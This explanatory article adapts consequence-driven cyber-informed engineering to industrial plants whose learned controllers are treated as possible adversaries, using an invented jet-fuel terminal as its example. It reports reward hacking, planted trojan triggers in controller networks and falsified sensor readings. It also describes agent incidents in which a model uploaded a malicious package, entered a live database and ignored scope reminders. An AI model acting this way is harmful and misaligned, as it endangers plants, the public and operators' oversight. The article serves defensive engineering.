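# Consequence-driven analysis of industrial plants when the learned controller is treated as the adversary

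## What a learned controller does in a plant, and how consequence-driven analysis works

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, or CCE, is a method for protecting industrial plants against sabotage through their digital systems. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory began developing it in 2016. A CCE team assumes that a skilled intruder is already inside, whereas an ordinary security review starts from the network and looks for ways to keep intruders out. The team lists the physical events that would stop the organisation from doing its job, then looks for changes to the plant that would make those events impossible to cause by digital means.

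The laboratory had human intruders in mind, but in some plants a learned controller now sends the commands to valves and pumps. This is a control system whose decision rule comes from training, on data or in simulation, rather than from an engineer's design. Such a controller can issue dangerous commands without any break-in. It may be faulty, its designers may have given it a badly specified goal, or someone may have tampered with it. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal other than the one its designers or operators intended. The main reason to think the method might carry over is that a CCE team does not need to know which of these is true to ask what harm engineers can still make physically impossible.

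No published CCE engagement seems to have treated a plant's own controller as the adversary. The four phases described below are the laboratory's, but applying them to a learned controller is an adaptation. The fuel terminal in the worked example is invented.

### The control loop and the layers around it

Most of a plant's control system consists of loops. In each loop, a sensor measures something, such as the flow of fuel in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a motor that opens or closes a valve. The sensor then measures the new flow, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

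The most common rule for the middle step is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, the command u is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error. The second responds to error that has built up over time, and so removes a small persistent offset. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. An engineer tunes the gains on these terms, Kp, Ki and Kd, and can use them to predict fairly well how the loop will respond to a disturbance.

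Loops like this run on basic controllers. A small installation usually uses a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. A large plant more often has a distributed control system (DCS), which is many such controllers under one set of operator screens. Above the basic controllers there may be a supervisory optimiser, a program that uses data from the whole plant to adjust the setpoints every few minutes, to save energy or raise output. The optimiser normally does not move the valves directly. It might lower the flow loop's setpoint from 1,000 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and the loop then adjusts the valve to reach the new flow.

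Two other kinds of equipment are meant to stop the plant when something goes wrong. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the basic controllers are commanding. Its logic is usually programmable, so a person with the right access could alter it. Non-programmable protection has no software to alter. A relief valve opens when the pressure under it overcomes a spring, a float switch opens an electrical contact when liquid lifts it, and a hardwired interlock is wiring that prevents one machine from running while another is in the wrong state. This difference is important in CCE because a digital adversary may be able to reach a safety instrumented system but cannot reprogram non-programmable protection.

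### Learned policies and where they run today

A learned controller replaces the written rule with a policy, a function that maps sensor readings to commands. A PID loop has three adjustable numbers, while a policy may have thousands or millions that nobody sets by hand.

Sometimes engineers train a policy to imitate the records of good operators. The plant deployments below used reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward after each step. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the total reward,

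r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Trial and error on a live plant would be expensive and dangerous, so most of the training takes place in a simulator. A policy trained this way is only as good as the simulator in the conditions that matter, and rare conditions near a physical limit are often the ones a simulator models worst. The reward also covers only what its designers put into it. If it has no term for a particular kind of damage, training gives the policy no reason to avoid that damage.

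The harm a bad policy can do depends on its command authority, meaning everything it can change in the plant, directly or through other systems and people. Some learned systems only advise, and an operator decides whether to act. Others write setpoints, so the ordinary control loops, and any limits engineers have built into them, still sit between the policy and the valves. Others drive the actuators directly. Advice can still cause harm if operators follow it out of habit, but there are more steps between the policy and the harm, and a person has a chance to notice the problem.

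Direct control is no longer experimental. Three of the clearest public cases come from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. The newest is version R7.02 of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, which went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions built in as standard, according to the product announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary and so a weaker source, describes an "AI control block" that runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary loops. The block computes commands from a trained model, and the operator follows it from the usual console, much like a PID loop.

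Operators can normally switch a PID loop to manual and set the valve themselves. If that description is right and the AI block works the same way, the operator's override passes through the same station as the policy. That is fine when the policy is merely performing badly, but less reassuring when someone has tampered with the station. The valves the block can write to presumably vary from plant to plant, since each plant's engineers decide which ones to connect. According to Le Fil IA, more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been deployed in over 100 countries since 1975, so a standard feature could in time reach many plants, though not all older installations will be upgraded.

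The Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia, which belongs to the oil company Aramco, is a larger case. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several cooperating reinforcement-learning agents there directly control acid gas removal, the step that strips unwanted gases out of raw natural gas with a solvent called amine. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and brought them into service in three phases, each covering more of the process. They then integrated the agents with the plant's existing CENTUM VP control system to use its safety functions. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually much less. These are the supplier's own figures, published while detailed evaluation was still under way. A CCE team would first want to find out which valves and setpoints the agents may write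 to, and which safety functions can override them and how, because the announcement does not include this information.

The Fadhili project builds on an earlier one. According to Le Fil IA, a learned controller ran two valves on a butadiene distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant then belonged to JSR but soon became part of ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, a repost of the supplier's announcement, calls this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant and reports steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions 40% lower than under manual control. Here at least, the extent of the controller's command authority is clear. In under five years, Yokogawa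 went from that trial to coordinated agents on the core of a gas-treatment unit, and then to learned control as a standard feature of its main product.

Automatic control is not always learned control. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. Remote adjustment of that kind does not require a trained policy, but it raises the same question about what the controller can write to, and CCE applies to it without adaptation.

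### The four phases of CCE

*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) recounts that laboratory researchers spent years finding and closing weaknesses in American energy infrastructure before realising that they could not patch every one. They wanted "a physical backstop" that would hold, or at least limit the damage, when the digital defences failed. CCE began with $300,000 of internal seed money, and its first trial was with the utility Florida Power and Light. The laboratory played the attacker against the utility's system, then identified engineering changes that would stop an attack from spreading through the whole network. It has since carried out more than 35 training and security engagements, and 11 companies hold licences to use the method. Oberhaus was writing for the laboratory, which calls the Florida trial a success without publishing a measure of it. Such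 omissions are common in security work because the details would help an attacker, but outsiders therefore have to judge CCE mostly on its reasoning.

*Countering Cyber Sabotage*, the laboratory's book on the method, which Sarah Freeman co-wrote, starts with a scenario in which intruders have been inside for some time, hold stolen credentials, and are getting ready to use functions intended only for trusted operators. This fits a learned controller surprisingly well, except that the controller needs no stolen credentials, because operators have given it some of those functions on purpose.

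The laboratory published a guide to each phase in 2020, and Freeman worked on all four.

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the first phase, consequence prioritization. The team begins by setting boundary conditions, which define how much harm the organisation could not bear (a cost, a length of outage, an amount of lost supply) and which systems the team will examine. The guide's example is an outage tied to a company's transmission lines or substations that costs more than one million dollars to repair. The team then lists events that would meet the conditions, drawing on past human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as known attacks, so that it does not overlook subtler forms of sabotage. It drops events that nobody could cause by digital means and scores the rest for severity. The worst become high-consequence events, which are physical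 events that someone could cause by digital means and that would stop the organisation from delivering its critical function. Senior managers then have to agree with the list, since the later phases need their money and their staff's time. The team gives little weight to how likely an attacker is to try, which suits a learned controller because its chance of going wrong in some rare condition is very hard to estimate.

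In system-of-systems analysis, the team works out how each high-consequence event could happen in this particular plant. It draws a simple block diagram, starts from the component that would have to misbehave, and works backwards through everything connected to it, including suppliers, contractors, maintenance routines and emergency procedures. The aim is what Freeman and colleagues call "perfect knowledge", the detailed understanding that normally only insiders have. The output is a system description, with a record of where each piece of information is kept and who can see it. This file would be very useful to an attacker, so the laboratory insists on a data protection plan before collection starts, but it argues that leaving the information uncollected is even more dangerous. For a learned controller, the team also has to examine the simulator, the training data, the reward and the route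 by which new versions of the policy reach the plant. The protection plan then has to keep the file out of anything the controller can read or its developers might train on.

During consequence-based targeting, the team writes out plausible attack scenarios. Each scenario has a technical approach, which covers access (how the attacker reaches the target), actions (what they do there), timing, and triggering (what sets off the harmful action). It also lists target details, such as the make, software and configuration of the devices involved, and critical needs, meaning the information and equipment the attacker would have to obtain. Freeman and colleagues compare the possible attacks to a tree, where the branches are the many ways in and the trunk is the set of choke points that every route must pass through. The team looks for the trunk. A learned controller already has most of the access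 it needs, because its designers gave it that access, so the analysis focuses on actions and triggers. The laboratory's guide describes a state trigger, which starts an attack when the process reaches a particular condition. An attacker has to build such a trigger with care, but a learned policy's output depends on the state of the process by design. If that output is harmful only at some rare combination of tank levels and flows, the plant has the equivalent of a state trigger, even though no one built one deliberately.

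The cycle ends with mitigations and protections. In the laboratory's terms, a protection makes it impossible to cause the event by digital means, while a mitigation only helps to detect it, respond to it or recover from it. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank with a PLC that runs the filling pump. If overfilling would be a high-consequence event, the team can fit a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply. No sequence of commands to the PLC can then overfill the tank, provided that the pump is the only way in and the switch works. The team compares its options, checks that they would not introduce new risks, and takes them to the organisation's leaders, who decide what to build. The team goes back to earlier phases when a scenario exposes a gap in what it knows.

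Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* outlines engagements that the laboratory and the Department of Energy support directly, and a self-driven version in which the company's own team does the work after training.

CCE is part of a wider programme called cyber-informed engineering, a set of principles that ask engineers to consider digital sabotage while designing a plant, keep designs simple, and use physical controls where they can do the job of software ones. CCE is a specific and expensive procedure, which organisations reserve for the few functions they cannot do without. An engineer who fits a mechanical relief valve on a new pipe so that its safety does not depend on software is practising cyber-informed engineering, even without a CCE study.

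### The fuel terminal

The worked example is a terminal whose critical function is to keep an airport supplied with jet fuel. Fuel arrives by pipe into three tanks, and a learned scheduler sets the pumps and valves. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for using less energy and keeping waiting times short. The reward has no term for a spill or a burst pipe. The scheduler drives equipment directly, as the agents at Fadhili do.

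| Feature | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Three, each with 500 m² of floor and 5,000 m³ of usable volume | 10 m of usable depth in each, 15,000 m³ in all |
| Inflow | 1,000 m³ an hour | The level in a single receiving tank rises 2 m an hour, and an empty tank fills in 5 hours |
| Import pipe | 3 km long, 0.4 m bore | Holds about 377 m³, moving at about 2.2 m a second at full flow |
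| Ordinary valves | Close in 60 seconds | At most 17 m³ passes while one closes |
| Emergency valve | Closes in 5 seconds | At most 1.4 m³ passes while it closes |
| Airport demand | 3,000 m³ a day | Three hours of import a day covers it, and full tanks last 5 days |
| Float switch | 0.5 m below each tank's rim, cuts power to the pump | 250 m³ of space above it, or 15 minutes of full inflow |

The plant is simpler than a real terminal, which would have more valves and several fuel suppliers, and the numbers are round. Both are realistic enough for the physics to be roughly right.

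Three events run through the analysis, and the scheduler's commands could contribute to any of them.

The first is a tank overfill. If the scheduler keeps a full tank's inlet open and the pump running, fuel eventually spills over the rim, with a serious risk of fire. An overfill takes hours from a low level, but once the liquid reaches the float switch, the tank overflows after only 15 more minutes of full inflow. If the switch has silently failed, an operator has very little time to notice and act.

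A pipe rupture from a pressure surge happens much faster. At full flow the pipe contains about 300 tonnes of moving fuel. When a valve shuts quickly, the fuel's momentum creates a wave of high pressure that travels back along the pipe. The emergency valve's speed makes it useful against an overfill but also makes it the more dangerous valve for the pipe. The float switches do not prevent a surge, since they respond only to the level in the tanks.

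The last event is a stop in supply, which would develop over days. Full tanks would carry the airport for five days, but the scheduler is not required to keep them full. Pumping uses energy, so a reward for saving energy may favour low stocks unless the designers add a term for reserves. With one day's fuel in the tanks, a short interruption could leave the airport without fuel. The float switches can also contribute, because each time one cuts power to the pump it stops the import. A scheduler that kept filling tanks up to their switches could interrupt the supply without causing a spill.

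## Deciding what to assume about the controller

Before a CCE team lists any events, it writes down its assumptions about the intruder. Freeman and colleagues set out three baseline assumptions. The intruder already has network and physical access, including every credential. The intruder understands the critical equipment well enough to damage it. The intruder also has the equipment, engineering expertise and tools that the attack needs. These assumptions deliberately favor the attacker, so that people don't strike an event off the list because they think no intruder would ever get that far.

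A learned controller is a different sort of adversary, and each assumption needs rewriting for it.

### The three baseline assumptions, rewritten

The controller has the access its designers gave it. In one respect this is less than an intruder has, since the terminal's scheduler holds no firewall passwords and cannot walk up to a tank. But the controller's use of its access looks normal. The team should assume that the controller can send any command its connections permit, at any time and in any order, even if it has never sent that command before. Engineers find this last possibility hard to keep in mind because they picture the controller sending the commands they saw during testing.

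A human intruder studies the plant, whereas a learned controller has only the plant's operating records or a simulator to go on, and these can mislead it even about common states. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a controller for hotel chilled-water valves. The first version trained in a simulator that predicted the effect of a command by finding the seven most similar moments in the building's logs and assuming that the same thing would happen again. The existing controller opens the valve when a room gets hot, so hot rooms go with open valves in the logs, and this method cannot tell that apart from an open valve heating the room. On 26 of the 45 units the researchers checked, simulated energy use moved in the opposite direction to the valve, although in the real data the two rose and fell together.

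A controller that has learned nothing about pressure surges cannot plan one, but it also cannot take care to avoid one. The team should therefore assume that the controller may send the most damaging commands even if it does not know they are dangerous.

The controller's main resource is that it is always present. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory heating controller that makes a decision every three minutes, or 480 a day. The hotel controller computes a valve position for each of 104 units every five minutes, or about 30,000 a day. At that rate, a condition that occurs once in 100,000 decisions occurs about twice a week. Unlike an intruder, who has to pick a moment and hope that nobody notices first, the controller will be there for every rare condition the plant passes through,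 on all of its loops at once, and it acts faster than any crew can check.

### Four grades of assumption

The team also has to decide how pessimistic its assumptions about the controller should be. There are four levels of pessimism, each with a plausible example at the terminal.

| Grade | What goes wrong | Example at the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | The plant enters conditions that the training did not cover, and the policy's commands there are poor | Snow closes the airport for a day. The simulator always included withdrawals, so the scheduler imports its usual 3,000 m³, enough to raise one tank by 6 m |
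| Reward-exploiting | The policy scores well on the reward in a way its designers did not want | The scheduler ends each import with the emergency valve, which closes in 5 seconds instead of 60. This saves 55 seconds of waiting and sends a surge along the pipe |
| Manipulated | Someone alters the readings that the policy receives, or the policy itself | An intruder makes a full tank's gauge read half full, and the scheduler goes on filling it |
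| Deliberately harmful | The policy aims at damage, for its own sake or as a means to something else | The scheduler lets stocks run down to one day's supply, then shuts the emergency valve at full flow. If the pipe bursts, the airport has one day of fuel left instead of five |

The grades are ordered by how much ill will the team assumes the controller has. The order has little to do with how bad the result is, because a faulty scheduler can spill as much fuel as a malicious one. The grades also overlap, and after an accident investigators might not be able to tell which one applied.

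### Why one worst case covers all four

Let U be the set of all command sequences that the controller's connections permit over some period. Let w stand for everything outside its control, such as the airport's demand or a float switch that has failed. H(u, w) is the harm that follows when the sequence u meets the conditions w. Whatever policy is running, and whatever it reacts to, the sequence it sends belongs to U. Therefore

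H(sequence sent, w) ≤ max H(u, w), taken over every u in U.

This inequality does not depend on the controller's motive. If the team can show that the right-hand side is tolerable, the result holds whether the policy is faulty, reward-exploiting, manipulated or malicious.

The worst outcome that any sequence of commands could cause is often easier to work out than the policy's actual behaviour. The worst sequence for a tank keeps the inlet open and the pump running until the tank overfills. For the pipe, it shuts the fastest valve at full flow. For the airport's supply, it imports nothing, so a stock of S cubic metres lasts S/3,000 days. None of this requires inspecting the network, though events that need several steps require calculating the reachable set.

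The bound holds only if U is complete. If the scheduler can raise its own limits or persuade an operator to open a valve, those actions belong in U. If the person who tampered with the scheduler also controls other parts of the plant's network, they can issue commands outside U, and the team needs ordinary CCE with a human intruder. The team also has to compute harm from the plant's true state, because a false gauge reading adds nothing to U but can disable a safeguard that relies on the same gauge. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of AI agents on electricity grids, notes that earlier research on such agents had not tested the case where the agent and its safety gate rely on the same corrupted evidence.

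Assuming the worst case gives a loose bound, so the team will plan against sequences that no real policy would ever send and spend some money on protection that is never needed. Better training also won't improve the assessment, because a careful policy and a careless one with the same connections get the same result. Performance can suffer even with a much milder safeguard than planning for the worst permitted sequence. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tested a safety check that simulated each proposed action one step ahead before a simulated grid controller could take it. Catastrophic failures fell significantly, but the controller became cautious and sometimes less efficient.

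A team could save money by assuming only the faulty grade, but it would then need evidence that its controller will never do anything worse. That is hard to argue given the record so far.

### Faults outside the training conditions

Lademann and colleagues ran the clearest test on real equipment. Their controller ran the high-temperature heating network of a research factory, which has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. It chose which units to run and at which of two settings, while the existing PLC kept control of the local loops. The simulator was good by the standards of the field, matching the real plant's accumulated energy over two days to within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

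In a 90-day simulated test, the learned controller had a smaller temperature shortfall than the rule-based one (0.9 K against 1.1 K) and a lower running cost (7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8). Over three days on the real network, its shortfall was 3.5 K while the rule-based controller's stayed at 1.1 K, and it cost slightly more to run (8.6 cents against 8.3). It also kept the second heat and power unit off throughout and repeatedly charged and discharged the storage, which differed sharply from the rules the operators were used to. Three days on one network is a small sample, and the two runs started from different temperatures, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the factory has far more sensors than most, and its engineers had calibrated the simulator against it, so a new policy would have less support at a typical plant.

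Ali and colleagues have less to report about outcomes because their hotel controller has run only in shadow mode, logging the valve positions it would choose without executing them. Its output still jumped between extremes on a class of fan units absent from its training data. When they replayed sixty days of records through an early form of the second version, its valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the incumbent controller. Such drift would not necessarily cause harm, but a team that had tested only the ordinary case would have had no reason to expect it.

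Most testing reports averages, which can hide this sort of behaviour completely. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, went looking for the worst case instead. They worked on data networks, where a bad decision slows a video and bursts nothing, but the method would suit any plant with a simulator. For each set of conditions e they measured the regret,

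R(e) = J(best; e) − J(learned; e),

where J is the total reward and "best" is the strongest of several hand-written rules under the same conditions. An outage that defeats every controller therefore gives a low regret. They then trained a search program to find the conditions with the highest regret. Three published controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance in the conditions it found. One of them, on a fast link with occasional packet loss, carried 94% less traffic than a standard rule. These are lower bounds, since a better search might find something worse.

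### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

The hotel study also shows how easily a sensible-looking reward can go wrong. The reward gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. The comfort penalty grows as the room drifts from its target temperature, reaches −1 at an error of 2°C, and then stays there. Suppose the designers also added a bonus of β for each unit of energy saved below a target T. Closing the valve permanently would lose at most 0.4 per step in comfort and gain 0.6 × β × T. Ignoring two small terms for valve movement and position, the controller would do better by keeping the valve closed whenever β × T exceeded about 0.67, however hot the room got. Ali and colleagues recognized this problem and set β to zero. The terminal's reward has no penalty for a spill or a burst pipe, not even a capped one.

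Researchers have built simulated test problems around flaws like this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses several, including a blood-glucose controller whose reward counts the cost of insulin and hospital visits. Training on that reward produces a policy that keeps costs down without minimising the patient's health risk. In another, a fleet of automated cars merging onto a highway is rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, although the real aim is a shorter average commute. Because the flaws are deliberate, these problems show how the mechanism works but not how often it occurs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in learning systems, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved, and concludes that reinforcement learning is exceptionally prone to exploiting its objective.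 The researchers chose the cases because they were striking, so the collection doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs either.

A designer who watches only the total reward may never notice how a controller earns it. Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, make this point for a simulated greenhouse, where a slightly higher score might come from better growth, a shortcut with the screens or a spell of good weather. They added a second reward, split into seven named parts such as temperature, humidity and lighting, and tested how well a simple decision tree could reproduce each of the policy's commands. With the new reward, a tree accounted for about 84% of the variation in the thermal screen commands, up from 65%. The two policies had almost the same ordinary score for a tomato crop, at 169.5 against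 168.8, but they behaved quite differently, and the one with the new reward was much easier for an engineer to read.

### Manipulated readings and planted triggers

An attacker who cannot alter the controller can still falsify the readings it receives. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a policy to hold voltages steady on a simulated distribution grid with 123 connection points. They then simulated an attacker who knew the full policy and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of normal voltage. Over 50 simulated days, the number of violations (voltages more than 5% from normal) rose from 650 with unaltered readings to 3,000 under a simple attack and 5,437 under a more careful one. The simple attack lowered the reward more despite causing fewer violations, which is one more reason not to use reward as a measure of physical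 harm.

Training against the attacks helped a great deal. A policy trained against the careful attack had no violations under either attack, but one trained only against the simple attack still had 257 under the careful one. The defence therefore worked against attacks the trainers had anticipated, whereas a CCE team assumes the attacker will use one they had not.

Tampering with the policy itself is harder to spot. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) trained a network to steer a simulated shop robot, then added a much smaller network beside it. The small network uses the robot's position, heading and destination to calculate a number that multiplies both wheel speeds. That number is 1 almost everywhere, which changes nothing, but inside a 20-centimetre square near the charging station it changes, and the robot either stops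 or speeds up. Going by the published layer sizes, the steering network has about 100,000 parameters and the hidden one about 4,600. The attacker needs access to the supply chain or the update process, and a test that happened to cover that square would reveal the tampering. At the terminal, the equivalent would be a deliberately built state trigger.

Other researchers have planted triggers during training. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), tampered policies for simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, failed every time the attacker activated the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a successful attack of this type on a real wheeled robot. None of these tests involved an industrial plant.

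Bringing the likelihood of an attack back into CCE would offer little reassurance, because AI models are getting better at planning attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan such attacks, and three of them produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts. The models had information about the targets and did not carry out any attacks, but planning is a large part of the expertise that such an attack used to require.

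### Deliberate harm and the 2026 agent incidents

No published case seems to show a plant controller that set out to cause damage. The closest evidence concerns general-purpose AI agents, which are language models that work by writing text and running code. In the best-documented cases, their task was to break into a computer.

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that come with the public versions.

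In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing these events as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled what it saw as real in only about 1% of its steps.

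The researchers also reran the episode from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the connection was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload at much the same rate, about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from taking that route. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in its context, and 40% of the time when three more steps had followed.

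Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in these incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. It attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, which puts the incidents closer to reward exploitation than to deliberate harm. The company was judging its own products, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation. In a simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

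Two of these findings matter for a plant that uses a language-model agent. Good behaviour in a simulator is weaker evidence of good behaviour in the plant if the agent can treat the real plant as another simulation. A written instruction not to touch a valve does not take that valve out of U, because the agent may stop following the instruction after a few steps. The valve is outside U only if the agent has no connection to it or if a block that the agent cannot alter stops its commands.

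### Whether the source of a command matters

The worst-case bound does not depend on who or what sent a command. Koelemij (2026) takes much the same position in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, drawing on more than 45 years in process automation. A reactor responds to its temperature, pressure and chemistry, so an operator's mistake, a software defect, a compromised optimiser and an autonomous AI can all cause the same runaway reaction, which can then escalate identically. In a high-hazard process, Koelemij writes, the initiating actor "is rarely the most important question". Koelemij argues that a system's authority matters more than its capability, and that the system that optimises a process should never also protect it.

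Once an event is under way, its physical course does not depend on who or what caused it. Fuel overflows a tank at the same rate whoever opened the valve. But before the event begins, a learned controller differs from a broken part in ways that matter.

A valve sticks now and then, but a learned policy with a systematic flaw can push against the same limit every day, so protective devices have to act more often.

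A controller that runs several loops can also make them fail together. Safety engineers often treat faults in separate loops as independent and multiply their probabilities. Suppose chance alone would leave the terminal's stock very low in one week out of 500 and damage the import pipe equally often. Both would then happen in the same week about once in 4,800 years, and a team could reasonably ignore the combination. If one scheduler sets both the stock and the valves, the multiplication is no longer valid, because a single error in training could produce both faults, even if the policy is not malicious.

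Warning signs may also be missing. Erratic flow usually reveals a failing valve. But if a scheduler imports 2,500 m³ a day instead of 3,000, it pumps for only half an hour less each day than it should, and people probably won't notice. After 24 days, tanks that started full hold only one day's supply. Koelemij also describes compromised systems that make small, individually plausible changes until the margin is gone, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

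The team can therefore ignore the controller's motive when it asks what could happen. To judge what would prevent it, though, the team needs to consider the nature of the controller, because safeguards that rely on rare demands, unrelated faults or an alert operator may be less effective against an adversarial controller.

### Small networks and useful controllers

A network of a few thousand numbers running a valve cannot intend anything or know that a plant exists, so a team can safely drop any scenario in which it chooses to wait for the inspectors to leave. Planning for a malicious controller still makes sense, because people can train harmful behavior into a network that small. The hidden network in the robot study was about that size, and it stayed dormant until the point at which its trainers meant it to act. A reward can have a similar effect even when nobody intends harm.

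Some controllers will be large models. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes language-model agents that choose corrective actions after a plant fault, test them in simulation, and hand over to the safety system if they find no safe plan in time. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a team of five such agents runs a simulated nuclear plant while an outsider injects messages. A rule-based stand-in for a human must approve high-impact actions, and the simulation blocks any attempt to disable a safety subsystem. According to *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, sustained manipulation could still cause these teams to lose critical safety functions.

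A team that assumes the worst case can usually shrink U rather than remove the controller. This matters because almost any valve can do damage if an adversary controls it, so removing every controller with a bad worst case would rule out all the useful ones. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a fixed rule in a home-heating trial blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C, and the learned controller optimised above that floor. Ali and colleagues let each valve move by no more than 10 percentage points every five minutes, so it takes at least 50 minutes to go from fully open to shut. The factory's heating network goes back to its old rules whenever the storage temperature leaves a set range.

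Each of these limits covers less than it seems to. The hotel rule slows a valve down but still lets it close completely. The factory's fallback range begins at 45°C in production mode, far below the 70°C target, so it did nothing about a shortfall of 3.5 K. All three limits are software, which a person with the right access could change, but they show that a learned controller can work inside a hard boundary. Hè and colleagues wrote rules that intervene only in the risky states their search had found. The worst gaps shrank by 79% to 85% in the first round, and normal performance held steady or improved slightly. The rules cover only failures like those the search found, so they reduce the worst case but don't put a firm limit on it.

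Some of the cost will remain. Limits on the scheduler's commands can't protect the airport if the scheduler imports nothing, because it is always allowed to send no command. The terminal therefore has to hold enough fuel to last until people notice and take over. If that takes two days, it needs a minimum stock of 6,000 m³, which someone other than the scheduler must enforce. The scheduler can use the remaining 9,000 m³ of storage to shift pumping to the cheapest hours.

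## Listing and scoring the events the controller could cause

Once the team has settled its assumptions, it can begin the first phase of CCE, which produces a ranked list of high-consequence events. Freeman and colleagues order the steps as objective, scope, boundary conditions, events, screening and scoring. They want everyone to agree on the boundary conditions before anyone proposes an event, presumably so that nobody sets the conditions to suit an event they already worry about.

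### Objective, scope and boundary conditions

The objective sets how much harm is too much. In ordinary CCE it combines the attacker's view of what damage is worth causing with the organisation's view of what damage it could survive. A learned controller may have no view about damage, so the team mostly has to rely on the organisation's. At the terminal, the team might decide that an event is too harmful if the airport has to ration fuel or if a spill needs the fire brigade.

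The scope lists the systems that the team will examine. An organisation may leave out systems that it does not control, such as its water supply, or that it lacks the time or money to examine. Leaving systems out is riskier when the adversary is a controller. The terminal company does not own the supplier's depot at the far end of the import pipe and cannot inspect it, but the scheduler could cause an event there if it can order fuel from the depot. The team should therefore exclude a system only if the controller cannot affect it, and should mark any system that the team cannot inspect as unexamined.

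The boundary conditions combine the two. For the terminal, they could cover any event in the tanks, pipe, pumps or valves, or in anything else the scheduler can instruct, that makes the airport ration fuel or requires the fire brigade.

### Where the events come from

Most hazardous plants already have hazard studies that list what can go wrong. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025), written for Idaho National Laboratory, reviews six standard methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a process and ask what would happen if a quantity departed from its design value, using phrases such as "no flow" and "high pressure". A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from equipment failures, such as failing open or leaking. In both, the engineers trace each deviation or failure to its worst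 credible consequence and note the safeguards against it.

At the terminal, "high level" in a tank leads to the overfill, "high pressure" in the pipe causes the rupture, and "no flow" stops the supply. The team can copy these consequences into its event list, but it should not copy the causes, because the engineers who wrote the study were thinking of parts that fail by chance.

Old hazard studies have gaps, however. Wright and colleagues found that most methods concentrate on the design stage and offer little guidance for a plant in operation, so the terminal's study may well be older than its scheduler. They also compared the methods with the twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering. No method covered more than seven, none covered supply chain security, and only one covered dependencies between systems. These last two gaps both affect a controller that an outside firm trained and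 several plants use.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was the method that covered seven principles. Its users start from the commands in a system instead of the broken parts, and one standard question is what happens if a necessary command never comes. If the company can afford only one new study, STPA looks like the best choice for a plant with a learned controller.

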